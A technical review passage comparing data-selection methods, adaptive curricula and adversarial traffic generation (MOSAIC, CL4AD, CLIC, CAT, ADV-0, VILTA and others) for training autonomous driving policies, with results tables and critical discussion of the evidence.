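Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared several ways of choosing training clips for a camera-based planner. They scored the planner on nine items, including collisions, lane keeping and progress, and used the combined score as a stand-in for closed-loop performance. The planner scored 72.0 after training on 1,000 clips. Adding 4,000 random clips raised the score to 80.4, and choosing clips for variety raised it to 83.6. Adding the 4,000 clips on which the planner was most uncertain raised it only to 73.5, possibly because a planner can be uncertain when several paths are equally good.

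Their own method, MOSAIC, gave 84.3. It divides the clips into clusters, for example by city, and uses small pilot runs to estimate how much each cluster would add:

expected gain from n clips = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here, a is the most the cluster can contribute, and τ determines how quickly additional clips from it stop helping. MOSAIC then repeatedly takes a clip from the cluster with the largest predicted gain. It started with clips from Boston and Singapore, moved to Pittsburgh as the gains from those two cities declined, and used Las Vegas last.

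On a smaller pool of 4,141 clips, Dimlioglu and colleagues also tried adding the lowest-scoring clips first. This method kept up with MOSAIC for the first 800 clips and then fell behind, although it still beat random selection. MOSAIC needed 2,400 clips to match training on the whole pool. The pattern resembles the Waymo results: difficult examples help most at first, but the policy needs variety to keep improving. The scores are averages over a whole test set, so they do not show how performance changed on the hardest cases.

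Developers already combine these criteria. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a closed-loop driving challenge, describes choosing 1,400 clips partly for rare manoeuvres and partly for resemblance to scenarios an earlier version of the model had failed.

All these methods can select only from driving that a fleet has recorded. STR2, a planner discussed in *SAH-Drive* (2025), achieved leading results on nuPlan's common scenarios through a larger network and more data, but it was only slightly better than the rule-based PDM-Closed on interPlan's hand-built scenarios. *SAH-Drive* attributes the small margin to a lack of long-tail scenarios in nuPlan. If that is right, reweighting nuPlan's recordings would not supply the missing scenarios.

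## Curricula that adapt during reinforcement learning

Most of the curricula in the Waymo studies rank scenarios before training starts and do not update the ranking as the policy learns. Reinforcement learning in a simulator makes the ranking easier to update, because the policy can retry any scenario and the developer can see whether it now succeeds. Studies of adaptive curricula mostly report how quickly a policy learns. Faster learning saves computation, but it improves the worst case only if the policy also fails less often at the end of training. Few of the studies measure that failure rate on a separate set of hard scenarios.

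### Prioritised level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced prioritised level replay in 2021. The method keeps a buffer of scenarios, or "levels" in video game terms, that the policy has already tried, and scores each by how much the policy could still learn from it. Koprulu and colleagues adapted the method to driving in a system called CL4AD.

1. At each sampling round, the program decides at random, with equal odds, whether to draw untried scenarios or to replay scenarios from the buffer.
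2. The policy drives the chosen scenarios in parallel.
3. When a run ends, the program scores the scenario, for example by estimated regret or by learnability, and stores the score in the buffer. If the buffer is full, the lowest-ranked scenarios drop out.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy on the recorded runs.
5. The cycle repeats. Replayed scenarios get new scores, and once the policy has tried every scenario, all draws come from the buffer.

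The probability of replaying scenario i depends on its rank and on the time since its last use:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × rank_i^(−1/β) / Σ_j rank_j^(−1/β) + ρ × age_i / Σ_j age_j

Rank 1 is the highest score, and age is the number of sampling rounds since the policy last drove the scenario. The weight on age, ρ, was 0.1 or 0.3 in this study. Age matters because a score reflects the policy at its last attempt. Without the age term, if the policy had since forgotten how to handle a junction, the old low score would keep that junction out of training and the forgetting would go undetected.

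The temperature β controls how strongly the sampler favours high ranks. The next table shows the shares given by the rank part of the formula for a buffer of 1,000 scenarios.

| Temperature β | Share of the top-ranked scenario | Share of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 13.4% | 69% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 18% |

Earlier work typically set β between 0.1 and 1, but Koprulu and colleagues found that 2 or 4 worked better with large scenario libraries. At those settings, the top-ranked tenth of scenarios gets 18% to 30% of the rank-based draws. This is much less concentrated than the fixed weighting in the Waymo study, where the hardest tenth supplied 57% of the samples.

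A later variant by Jiang and colleagues scores newly drawn scenarios but updates the policy only on replayed ones. They report better transfer to unseen levels. CL4AD trains on every scenario it draws, and nobody has yet tested whether training only on replayed ones would help in self-play driving at this scale.

### Mutated scenarios and trained teachers

Replay can only choose among existing scenarios. ACCEL extends replay by making small random changes to high-regret scenarios from the buffer and keeping the altered versions that score highly. In driving, a change might add a car or move another car's starting point.

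PAIRED instead trains a second network, the teacher, to propose scenarios. A third network, the antagonist, attempts the same scenarios as the driving policy, and the teacher's reward is how much better the antagonist does. This difference is an estimate of regret, so the teacher gets no reward for impossible scenarios. Training is unstable because all three networks keep changing. A later version, RE-PAIRED, makes training more stable by replaying the proposals that produced high regret.

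Both approaches have been tested in CARLA. According to Koprulu and colleagues, *Scenario-based curriculum generation for multi-agent autonomous driving* (2024) found that RE-PAIRED speeds up the training of driving policies, and *Automatic curriculum learning for driving scenarios* (2025) found the same for ACCEL. Faster training doesn't show whether the finished policies crash less in rare situations.

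ACCEL and PAIRED are harder to apply to recorded traffic. ACCEL's mutations have to keep the scene drivable and consistent with the map, and PAIRED's teacher needs a way to describe a whole scene in parameters. GPUDrive, the simulator CL4AD uses, identifies each recorded scenario only by a number, so there are no scene parameters for ACCEL to mutate or PAIRED to generate.

### CL4AD on Waymo recordings

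Koprulu and colleagues trained policies on 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 scenarios from Waymo's public dataset. One policy controlled every vehicle, and each vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. Each training run lasted 2 billion steps. They compared uniform sampling with seven versions of replay and four simple rules. Each version of replay had its own score and sampling settings tuned for that score. The rules favoured scenarios with many vehicles, few vehicles, fast traffic or widely spaced traffic.

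With 1,000 scenarios, replay reached a 99% success rate on test scenarios about a billion steps sooner than uniform sampling, cutting the time needed by 77%. These figures imply that uniform sampling took roughly 1.3 billion steps, or about 39 hours on the graphics processor used, while replay took roughly 0.3 billion steps, or about 9 hours. Scoring and sampling added only about 1% to the training time. Replay also needed 40% fewer steps than the simple rule favoring sparse traffic and 66% fewer than the one favoring dense traffic.

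The reduction in training steps persisted in larger libraries. The best versions needed over 55% fewer steps than uniform sampling with 10,000 scenarios and 72% fewer with 80,000. At the largest scale, however, simply preferring dense traffic worked as well as replay. That rule requires only a vehicle count, with no scoring network or record of past attempts, so the adaptive score added nothing over a much simpler method there. Bronstein and colleagues had raised a similar possibility about Waymo's difficulty model. But with 1,000 scenarios, preferring sparse traffic had worked better, so a developer who chose between the two rules in a small trial would have chosen the wrong one. Koprulu and colleagues had only two training runs per method at the largest scale, so they could also have missed a modest difference between replay and the dense-traffic rule.

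The score may lose its advantage in a large library partly because it goes out of date. The program draws a batch of 800 scenarios about 1,000 times in a run, so the policy sees each scenario about 800 times on average in a library of 1,000, but only about ten times in a library of 80,000. Most scores in the larger library therefore come from a much earlier policy. Self-play makes scores go out of date faster, because a vehicle that learns to drive differently creates new conflicts for the others in the scene. This happens most in dense traffic, which may be why preferring dense scenarios works well.

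### Are the finished policies safer?

The 99% success rate is weak evidence of safety because it counts vehicles as successful even if they collided on the way to their goals. The test goals were also only about one second of driving away, which left the policy little time to crash. The goals were this close because Waymo withholds the later part of its public test recordings and GPUDrive places each goal at the last recorded position.

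Koprulu and colleagues plot collision rates over the course of training but do not tabulate the final ones. In a check with 1,000 scenarios, several replay settings brought collisions and road departures close to zero about a quarter of the way through a full-length run. The main result is about how much training is needed, since the researchers do not evaluate policies separately on hard scenarios or claim that uniform sampling ends with more collisions.

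A separate evaluation gives some information about the final behaviour of the policies trained on 1,000 scenarios. It measures how closely simulated driving resembles recorded driving, using the metrics of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, where 1 is the best score. The ranges cover the seven replay curricula.

| Measure | Other vehicles | Uniform sampling | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | Controlled by the policy | 0.689 | 0.628–0.657 |
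| Collisions | Controlled by the policy | 0.855 | 0.824–0.863 |
| Road departures | Controlled by the policy | 0.901 | 0.685–0.804 |
| Overall realism | Log replay | 0.669 | 0.556–0.624 |
| Collisions | Log replay | 0.769 | 0.749–0.768 |
| Road departures | Log replay | 0.804 | 0.424–0.649 |

Replay and uniform sampling score nearly the same on collisions, but uniform sampling scores clearly higher on road departures. The recorded drives score 0.999 on both measures, so a low score on road departures probably means the policy leaves the road more often than people do.

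Koprulu and colleagues attribute the difference to uniform sampling staying closer to the natural distribution of the data. They add that a curriculum cannot make driving more realistic if the reward ignores realism. This explains why replay did not help, but it is less clear why it would make road departures worse, since the reward penalises them. The vehicles were on average 8 to 10 metres from their recorded paths, which is too far for a one-second drive, so this evaluation probably used longer drives than the main test. The longer drives may have exposed faults that the main test missed.

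When Koprulu and colleagues limited the buffer to the 100 highest-ranked scenarios, the policy reached high success rates early but collided and left the road more often until about 600 policy updates into training. They suggest that the remaining safety failures were in scenarios that the small buffer left out.

### Curricula from predicted accidents

Niu and colleagues report results on hard and easier scenarios separately. Their method, Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula (CLIC), uses the accident predictor described earlier. In each of ten rounds, CLIC tests the policy on 4,096 scenarios and trains it on 128.

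The library holds 65,494 scenarios on a straight three-lane highway. A generator produced them by training one to four cars to attack an automated vehicle, which had an accident in 81% of them. But the attacks were tailored to that vehicle, and an untrained policy avoided an accident in 62% of the scenarios. Niu and colleagues divided the library by whether this untrained policy passed or failed each scenario.

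The table gives success rates in percent after training, averaged over five runs.

| Training scenarios | All | Failed before training | Passed before training | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.4 | 55.5 | 87.4 | 31.4 |
| Half random, half recent failures | 76.4 | 58.4 | 87.2 | 30.8 |
| Recent failures only | 77.5 | 60.3 | 87.9 | 28.6 |
| Gradually more cars | 76.2 | 58.0 | 87.4 | 30.2 |
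| CLIC | 79.8 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 28.9 |

Compared with random selection, CLIC improved success by 6.8 percentage points on the harder scenarios and by 2.9 points on the easier ones. The Waymo curricula, by contrast, generally lost some performance on easy segments. However, even CLIC's easier scenarios come from an attack generator, so they are not ordinary driving. The comparison with random selection also doesn't show that, after CLIC, the policy failed nearly 10% of the scenarios it had passed before any training.

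If the reported spreads are standard deviations, CLIC's overall lead over random selection is about three standard errors, but its lead over training on recent failures is only 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance. Most of the benefit may therefore come from training on failures rather than from the predictor. CLIC's success rate also ranged from 76.5% to 79.8% when Niu and colleagues changed how strongly the learning algorithm encourages random exploration, a setting unrelated to the curriculum.

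The policy drove 8% slower than the policy trained on random scenarios, but its collisions per metre were still about 17% lower, so the shorter distance it covered does not explain the gain. It also changed its acceleration more abruptly, and its lateral acceleration averaged 6.4 m/s², about two-thirds of the acceleration due to gravity, which a passenger would find violent.

In a further test, Niu and colleagues impaired a trained policy's awareness of cars ahead and to the left. CLIC chose scenarios with cars in that area 28% of the time, compared with 17% for the intact policy. The curriculum can evidently respond to a particular weakness, but the test did not measure whether the extra training fixed it.

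The training and test scenarios come from the same library. Ten rounds use at most 1,280 training scenarios, so about 98% of the library is new to the policy, but the road and the attack generator never change. CLIC therefore shows that concentrating on current failures works better than random sampling within one kind of attack, but not that the skill carries over to other kinds of attack or other roads. The policy also collides about once every 200 metres.

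### Traffic that helps or hinders

A curriculum can change how the surrounding cars behave instead of choosing among stored scenarios. In *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025) train a teacher network that controls all the other cars at a junction in the CARLA simulator. The student is the driving policy, which receives camera images and lidar measurements.

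A difficulty setting λ determines what the other cars gain from the student's performance. At λ = 1, they earn a reward when the student does well, so they clear its path. At λ = 0, they mostly pursue their own destinations, and at λ = −1, they earn a reward when the student does badly. The reward for a car at distance d from the student is approximately

(1 − K) × (1 − |λ|) × own driving reward + K × λ × student's driving reward, where K = exp(−d²/50)

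Neither |λ| nor 1 − |λ| may fall below 0.1, so every car gives some weight to both its own driving and the student's. At the hardest setting, a car 5 metres away gives the student's failure about 15 times the weight of its own good driving. A car 15 metres away gives its own driving about nine times the weight of the student's, so only nearby cars have much reason to obstruct the student.

The teacher and the student take turns training. The difficulty rises one step when the student succeeds in more than 75% of episodes and falls one step when it succeeds in fewer than 25%. In 30% of cases the student practises on an easier level to reduce forgetting.

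Abouelazm and colleagues compared this student with an identical one trained in CARLA's standard rule-based traffic. They tested both at three junctions not used to train either. All figures except speed are percentages of episodes.

| Test traffic | Training | Success | Collision | Off road | Timeout | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Curriculum | 72 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 2.21 |
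| | Rule-based | 76 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 1.35 |
| Helpful (λ = 1) | Curriculum | 65 | 31 | 0 | 4 | 1.81 |
| | Rule-based | 43 | 38 | 1 | 18 | 0.81 |
| Neutral (λ = 0) | Curriculum | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 1.73 |
| | Rule-based | 47 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Hostile (λ = −1) | Curriculum | 40 | 58 | 2 | 0 | 1.63 |
| | Rule-based | 41 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that the curriculum student generalises better and drives more safely in rule-based traffic, but their figures contradict the safety claim. The curriculum student collided in seven times as many episodes there as the other student, and its success rate and average reward were also lower. In hostile traffic, the study's closest equivalent to a hard slice, the two students were practically equal, although only the curriculum student had trained with the teacher used in that test.

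The curriculum student drove considerably faster. The other student often waited until every car had cleared the junction, which explains its timeouts and would be unacceptable on a busy road. But this is mainly evidence that the curriculum made the policy more assertive. The curriculum student's clearest gain in success was in helpful traffic, the easiest of the teacher's settings.

The curriculum may not have worked as intended. On the test junctions, the student succeeded in 65% of episodes in helpful traffic, below the 75% it needed to advance to the next level. Unless it did much better on the training junctions, it would have had little reliable skill to build on at the harder levels.

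### Searching for a schedule

The methods so far rely on a score, such as regret or predicted risk, to identify the scenarios worth training on. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead try different mixes of scenarios and keep those that produce the best policies. Each new policy starts with the skills its parent learned, as in Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

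The search runs for 12 generations of ten candidates each. A candidate consists of a policy and a description of its training scenarios, including traffic density, speed and following distance. Each policy is trained for 25,000 steps on its own mix of scenarios, and then all policies are evaluated on the same test. To make the next generation, the program reuses the best candidates' policies and combines and alters their scenario descriptions.

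Ye and colleagues then averaged the successful mixes into a fixed schedule of six stages. The schedule starts with dense traffic at close distances and moves to calm traffic, then to fast, dense interactions. The longest stage has sparse traffic on roads with prominent boundaries. The last 50,000 of the 300,000 steps return to slow or gentle driving with large gaps. The Waymo schedule in the previous section, by contrast, moved toward the hardest segments and stayed there.

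They compared the schedule with three other methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator: replay of the recorded scenarios, a three-stage curriculum from easy to hard, and Closed-loop Adversarial Training (CAT), which alters recorded traffic to create conflicts. They trained five policies with each of the four methods, starting from the same 400 Waymo recordings, and tested them on ordinary recordings, 100 from Waymo and 83 from nuScenes. The table gives percentages.

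| Training | Waymo success | Waymo collision | nuScenes success | nuScenes collision | nuScenes off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenarios | 79.6 | 18.2 | 65.5 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Easy to hard | 81.0 | 15.2 | 66.5 | 22.9 | 9.2 |
| CAT | 81.6 | 16.2 | 66.5 | 20.0 | 10.6 |
| Six-stage schedule | 85.4 | 13.2 | 69.2 | 21.9 | 5.3 |

The schedule reduced collisions on the Waymo recordings by more than a quarter compared with training on recorded scenarios. On nuScenes, collisions hardly changed, and most of the improvement came from fewer road departures. The Waymo reduction amounts to about five scenarios in a test of 100, or about 3.4 standard errors across training runs. The schedule's lead over the easy-to-hard curriculum is only about 1.3 standard errors. None of these results comes from a separate set of difficult scenarios, so the study cannot show whether the schedule helps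 most in rare and dangerous cases.

The comparison also favours the schedule in two ways. First, each method had 300,000 training steps, but finding the schedule took another 3 million. Ye and colleagues argue that later users can spread these extra steps over many policies, though they have not shown that the schedule works with another learning algorithm or simulator. Second, the search selected candidates partly by their results on 50 nuScenes recordings. The final test used 83 separate recordings, but the schedule had still been indirectly fitted to nuScenes, and the other methods had not.

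The best policy from the search had a collision rate of 13.3% on nuScenes, much lower than the schedule's, but 16.0% on Waymo, which is worse than the schedule's. It came from one run. When Ye and colleagues replaced the search with random mixes from the same pool of scenarios, the overall score fell from 84.0 to 71.8. This suggests that variety alone does not explain the gain, although each of these scores also comes from one run.

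### Targeted variety or enormous scale

The choice of scenarios may matter less than how many variations of each the policy trains on. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a highway traffic simulator to compare freely flowing traffic with scenarios designed around particular interactions, such as a braking car ahead or a merge from a slip road. Each design has adjustable parameters, so they could generate many versions of it.

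The policy learned more from the targeted scenarios than from free traffic, probably because the targeted scenarios guarantee an interaction. Training on fewer variations led to more unsafe driving. These findings support training on difficult situations but count against repeating a small number of them. If a curriculum keeps drawing the same few hard merges, the policy may learn to handle those merges but not merging in general.

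Zhang and colleagues also found that existing reinforcement learning methods struggled with many of the scenarios, which they attribute to the policies' lack of foresight. Most such policies output steering and throttle only for the present moment, but merging into a crowded lane requires planning several seconds ahead. Their alternative considers about 10,000 possible paths at each decision and takes the one with the highest predicted value. If they are right, an adaptive curriculum could keep selecting crowded merges because the policy fails at them, even though the policy needs a different design rather than more practice.

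*Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025) introduced GigaFlow, the large self-play system mentioned earlier, which relies on scale and does not single out hard cases. It completed 1.6 billion simulated kilometres of training within ten days. Koprulu and colleagues report that the resulting policy outperformed specialised ones on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although it had not trained on any of these benchmarks. This is stronger evidence of transfer than there is for any curriculum in this section. CL4AD, CLIC and the student-teacher framework were each tested in the simulator in which they trained, and the six-stage schedule's test differed from its training only in the source of the recordings.

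GigaFlow therefore shows that a policy can drive well in unfamiliar simulators without training on a curated set of hard cases. Self-play probably produces many difficult cases by itself, since each improvement in the policy also changes the traffic around it. Training covers about a billion simulated miles, so even a conflict that arose once in 100 million miles would occur about ten times.

These benchmark results do not show that curation is useless. They are mostly averages over a benchmark's scenarios, which can hide a high failure rate in the worst 1%, and no matching run used a curriculum. CL4AD's savings suggest that replay might have reached the same level with much less computation, though scores would go out of date even faster in such a large system. More simulated driving also cannot prepare a policy for a hazard that the simulator never produces, such as a ladder falling from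 a lorry.

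## Training against generated adversarial traffic

In adversarial training, a program called the adversary changes how one or more nearby cars move to make the driving policy perform badly, and the policy then trains in the altered traffic. An adversary can turn an uneventful recording into a near-crash, whereas replay curricula can only reuse existing scenarios. But the policy may learn to handle one adversary without becoming safer among human drivers.

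### A game between the policy and the traffic

Researchers usually write the problem as a min-max game:

maximise over θ: minimise over ψ: J(θ, ψ)

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, ψ the adversary's, and J the policy's expected return in the resulting traffic. The inner minimisation finds the traffic in which the current policy does worst, and the outer maximisation improves the policy in that traffic. The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

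In practice, developers hold either the policy or the adversary fixed while they update the other, and then swap. They usually can't compute gradients for the whole game at once, because most simulators don't provide a gradient of the final score with respect to a car's movements. When the updates alternate, training can cycle. For example, the adversary may cut in from the left until the policy can handle it, then switch to the right while the policy loses its ability to handle cut-ins from the left.

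An unrestricted adversary would win by swerving into the car at the last moment. The policy would crash whatever it did, so it couldn't learn which action was better. If the policy could avoid the crash only by never setting off, it would learn to stay parked. The rules of the game allow both outcomes, but neither improves real driving.

The adversary therefore has to stay close to how people drive. A common method is to start from a model of ordinary traffic and penalise the adversary's KL divergence from it. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a neighbouring car cuts in sharply in 1% of ordinary scenarios, an adversary that raises this to 2% has a KL divergence of about 0.004 from ordinary traffic, and one that raises it to 50% has about 1.6.

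### Gradients and resampling

KING, which Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets around the missing gradients by differentiating only one part of the simulation, the kinematic bicycle model. This is a set of equations that calculates a car's next position from its steering and acceleration. KING uses the gradients to calculate how each command to an attacking car should change to bring it closer to the vehicle under test, adjusts the commands slightly, and repeats. The resulting movements are physically possible for a car, but a driver would not necessarily choose them.

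CAT, which the previous section compared with the six-stage schedule, instead chooses among predicted trajectories. A motion prediction network proposes several future trajectories for a nearby car, each with a probability based on how people drive in Waymo's recordings. CAT multiplies each probability by the chance that the trajectory collides with the policy's path, then picks the trajectory with the highest product.

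| Predicted movement | Probability in ordinary traffic | Chance of collision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Cuts in | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Swerves across two lanes | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.001 |

CAT would pick the cut-in here, because the swerve is more dangerous but far less likely.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduced a method called ADV-0 and compared it with other attacks on a policy trained only on recorded traffic. The policy collided in 16.8% of the unaltered scenarios, 21.3% of scenarios under KING, 36.8% under CAT, 40.7% under ADV-0, and 69.6% under a hand-written rule that bends another car's path to intercept the policy's car. KING's rate may be low partly because it was adapted to a different test environment. The comparison includes no policy trained against KING, so it does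 not show how useful KING's scenarios are as training data.

In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, training with CAT reduced the collision rate on ordinary Waymo recordings by 2 percentage points. In the ADV-0 paper, it reduced the rate from 20.9% to 18.3% in recorded traffic and from 36.8% to 31.3% in traffic that CAT itself had altered.

### Vision-language models as adversaries

In CurricuVLM, by Sheng and colleagues, GPT-4o diagnoses the driving policy's weaknesses. A generator uses this diagnosis to change the trajectories of background vehicles so that the danger comes from the direction where the policy is weak. A schedule controls how these scenarios enter training. Sheng and colleagues report better success, efficiency and safety than earlier methods on both regular and safety-critical Waymo scenarios, and find that the approach works with three reinforcement learning algorithms.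 Because the generator receives only a direction, it would be useful to compare GPT-4o with a simple program that counts crashes by direction.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *VILTA* that such two-stage systems are limited to what the downstream generator can produce. Their method has a vision-language model edit the attacking car's path directly.

1. The program selects the car nearest to the policy's vehicle within a set radius. A fixed rule assigns it one of six manoeuvres according to its position. A car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, for example, and an oncoming car crosses the centre line or makes a U-turn.
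2. The program drafts a normal path for that car. The path begins by continuing the car's present speed and rate of turn, and gradually shifts towards the lane's waypoints on the map.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a top-down view of the scene, judges the risk and edits the draft to carry out the manoeuvre.
4. The program smooths the result, blends its beginning with the normal path, and passes it through a controller so that a real car could follow it.

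Chen and colleagues had the language model edit existing paths because the ones it generated from scratch were not challenging enough. The model's role is still limited, since the rule already determines which car attacks and how.

VILTA trained a policy in one CARLA town, alternating between edited and ordinary traffic, and tested it there and in two other towns. The comparison included CAT and VLM-RL, the reinforcement learning system that VILTA's inputs and part of its reward come from. The table averages results across the three towns.

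| Training | Crashes, challenging traffic | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, challenging | Route completed, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 25% | 70% | 85% |
| CAT | 57% | 29% | 63% | 88% |
| VILTA | 34% | 21% | 79% | 90% |

These percentages come from very few drives. The averages and spreads that Chen and colleagues report for each town are all consistent with testing three trained policies on ten drives each. If that is how they tested, VILTA's policies crashed in 31 of 90 drives in challenging traffic and VLM-RL's in 43, a difference of less than two standard errors. In ordinary traffic, the counts were 19 and 23, which is no evidence of a difference. CAT's policies had the highest crash rate in ordinary traffic but also the fewest collisions per kilometre, 1.6 compared with VILTA's 4.8.

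The challenging traffic also appears to use VILTA's own rule for choosing the dangerous car. Only VILTA's policies had been trained with that rule, so part of their lead may come from familiarity with the test.

### How ADV-0 trains both sides

Unlike CAT, ADV-0, first released in March 2026 and later revised, chooses attacks by how much they reduce the policy's return rather than by the chance of a collision, and it keeps training the network that proposes them.

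1. A motion prediction network takes a recorded Waymo scenario and proposes 32 trajectories for one nearby car.
2. A quick calculation estimates the policy's return against each trajectory. It lays the trajectory over the policy's last five drives through the same scenario and checks progress, collisions and road departures. If the policy has never driven the scenario, it first drives the unaltered recording once.
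3. The program draws one trajectory at random, with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the estimated return and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature nearly always selects the most harmful trajectory, and a high one makes the choice more even.
4. The policy drives against the chosen trajectory and learns from its reward. The reward pays for progress and speed, adds 10 points for reaching the destination, and deducts 10 for a crash or for leaving the road.
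5. After every five policy updates, the adversary's network trains on pairs of its own proposals. The two estimated returns must differ by more than 5 points and the two paths by more than 2 metres. The network learns to prefer the trajectory that harms the policy more.

The preference update comes from a method for training language models on human preferences, with the estimated return in place of a human judge. If trajectory Y_w is more harmful than Y_l, the loss is

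−log σ(τ × [log(G(Y_w)/G_ref(Y_w)) − log(G(Y_l)/G_ref(Y_l))])

G is the probability that the adversary's network gives a trajectory, G_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original network, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the network makes the harmful trajectory more likely, relative to the frozen copy, and the other one less likely. In theory, the best adversary for a given policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

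G_ref(Y) × exp(−J(Y)/τ)

This is ordinary traffic, reweighted towards movements that harm the policy.

The quick estimate in step 2 assumes that the policy will drive as it did before, whatever the other car does. ADV-0 checked this estimate by simulating 12,800 attacks in full. The estimate correctly ordered 80% of clearly different pairs of trajectories and identified the most harmful of the 32 trajectories 61% of the time. The policy's average return was 29.9 against the trajectories the estimate chose, 27.6 against the truly worst ones, and 43.2 against random ones.

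Scoring attacks by return also reveals failures other than crashes, such as stalling at a junction. Non-collision failures made up 21% of outcomes under these attacks and 8% under attacks chosen for collisions alone. A run of a million steps took moderately longer with the more elaborate adversary, at 5.9 hours compared with 4.0 hours for CAT.

### Testing each policy against every adversary

ADV-0's developers tested whether the training carries over to other opponents. They trained policies in five ways on 400 Waymo scenarios and tested all of them on another 100. Four adversaries altered the test scenarios in turn. One of them, SAGE, is a generator that none of the policies had trained against. The table gives crash rates in percent, averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms with five training runs each. "ADV-0, fixed" is a version whose adversary is never updated.

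| Test traffic | ADV-0 | ADV-0, fixed | CAT | Hand-written rule | Recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 15.9 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| Altered by ADV-0 | 28.9 | 31.7 | 33.2 | 33.1 | 37.4 |
| Altered by CAT | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 36.8 |
| Altered by SAGE | 26.3 | 27.0 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| Altered by the hand-written rule | 21.7 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 27.9 | 31.0 |
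| Average | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 32.0 |

ADV-0 reduced the average crash rate by a quarter compared with training on recorded traffic alone, and by 14% compared with CAT. Its average was lower than CAT's with each of the six algorithms. About half of the lead over CAT comes from scoring attacks by return, which is the main difference between CAT and fixed ADV-0, and the rest comes from the preference updates.

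A policy that had overfitted to its own adversary would improve most in that adversary's traffic. ADV-0 does not show this pattern. Compared with training on recorded traffic, it reduced crashes by 23% against its own attacks, 26% against CAT's and 30% against the hand-written rule. CAT reduced crashes by 15% against its own attacks and 16% against the hand-written rule, and policies trained on the hand-written rule improved more against CAT than against the rule itself. These averages hardly support the ADV-0 paper's description of the other methods as doing well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones.

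However, the test covers a narrow range of opponents. ADV-0 and CAT start from the same motion prediction network, all the attacks alter the same 100 scenarios, and the test uses the same simulator as training. ADV-0's gain was largest against the hand-written rule, which is encouraging because that rule is the most independent of the four adversaries.

On recorded traffic, the average crash rate fell from 20.9% to 15.9%, but the improvement varied widely between algorithms. The rate fell by almost 9 percentage points with soft actor-critic but by only 0.3 points with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same scenario. With a third algorithm, TD3, CAT had a lower crash rate than ADV-0 (16.0% versus 18.7%).

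ADV-0 can also improve planners already trained by imitation. After further training with ADV-0, the average crash rate of PlanTF, a planner by Cheng and colleagues, fell from 35.7% to 26.3%. On recorded traffic it fell less, from 22.0% to 19.9%. The paper reports no results for a planner given the same further training in ordinary traffic, so reinforcement learning alone may have produced part of the gain.

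### Naturally dangerous recordings

Generated attacks may differ from real dangers on the road, so ADV-0 also searched 500 other Waymo segments for naturally occurring dangerous or unusual driving. It selected scenes with a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, a post-encroachment time below 1 second, abrupt braking or jerky movement, or an unusual combination of trajectories. It counted a near miss when the policy came within half a metre or one second of a collision but did not crash. The last column gives the share of time in which the policy would have had to brake harder than 6 m/s² to avoid a collision.

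| Training | Near misses, log replay | Near misses, reactive traffic | Hard braking needed, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 61.0% | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| CAT | 75.4% | 83.0% | 44.8% |
| Hand-written rule | 68.8% | 74.5% | 48.8% |
| Recorded traffic only | 85.1% | 89.5% | 69.7% |

No adversary created these scenes, so they are better evidence of transfer than the cross-test. But a drive that ends in a crash does not count as a near miss, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more often, and the results for these scenes do not include crash rates. ADV-0 also does better in the last column, which does not have this flaw.

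The groups are small, with roughly 16 to 37 scenes each. Some of the scenes may not have been dangerous. About 7% of the segments fell below the limit of 0.4 seconds, which is less time than a driver needs to react. If so many drivers had been that close to a collision, many would have crashed. Tracking errors or cars passing closely side by side probably explain some of these readings.

### Why the harshest adversary trained a worse policy

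Always training on the most harmful attack, as the min-max formula suggests, did not produce the best policy in ADV-0's experiments with different temperatures. Performance was best at τ = 0.1. It was worse near zero, where the program always picks the attack with the lowest estimated return, and at 5, where the choice is more random. ADV-0 suggests that relentless attacks may overwhelm the policy early in training, before it can learn anything general. Similarly, the hand-written rule caused by far the most crashes as an attack but was less useful than CAT for training.

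The advantage of 0.1 over zero is harder to explain. Taken literally, the formula already strongly favors the most harmful attacks at 0.1. Lowering the policy's return by one more point multiplies an attack's odds of being chosen by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the choice is random only among attacks that are almost equally harmful. Even at τ = 5, an attack that lowers the return by 10 points more than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen. Unless the software rescales the returns first, the experiment compares different degrees of a strong preference for harmful attacks, and variety among nearly equal attacks may be enough to explain why 0.1 does better than zero.

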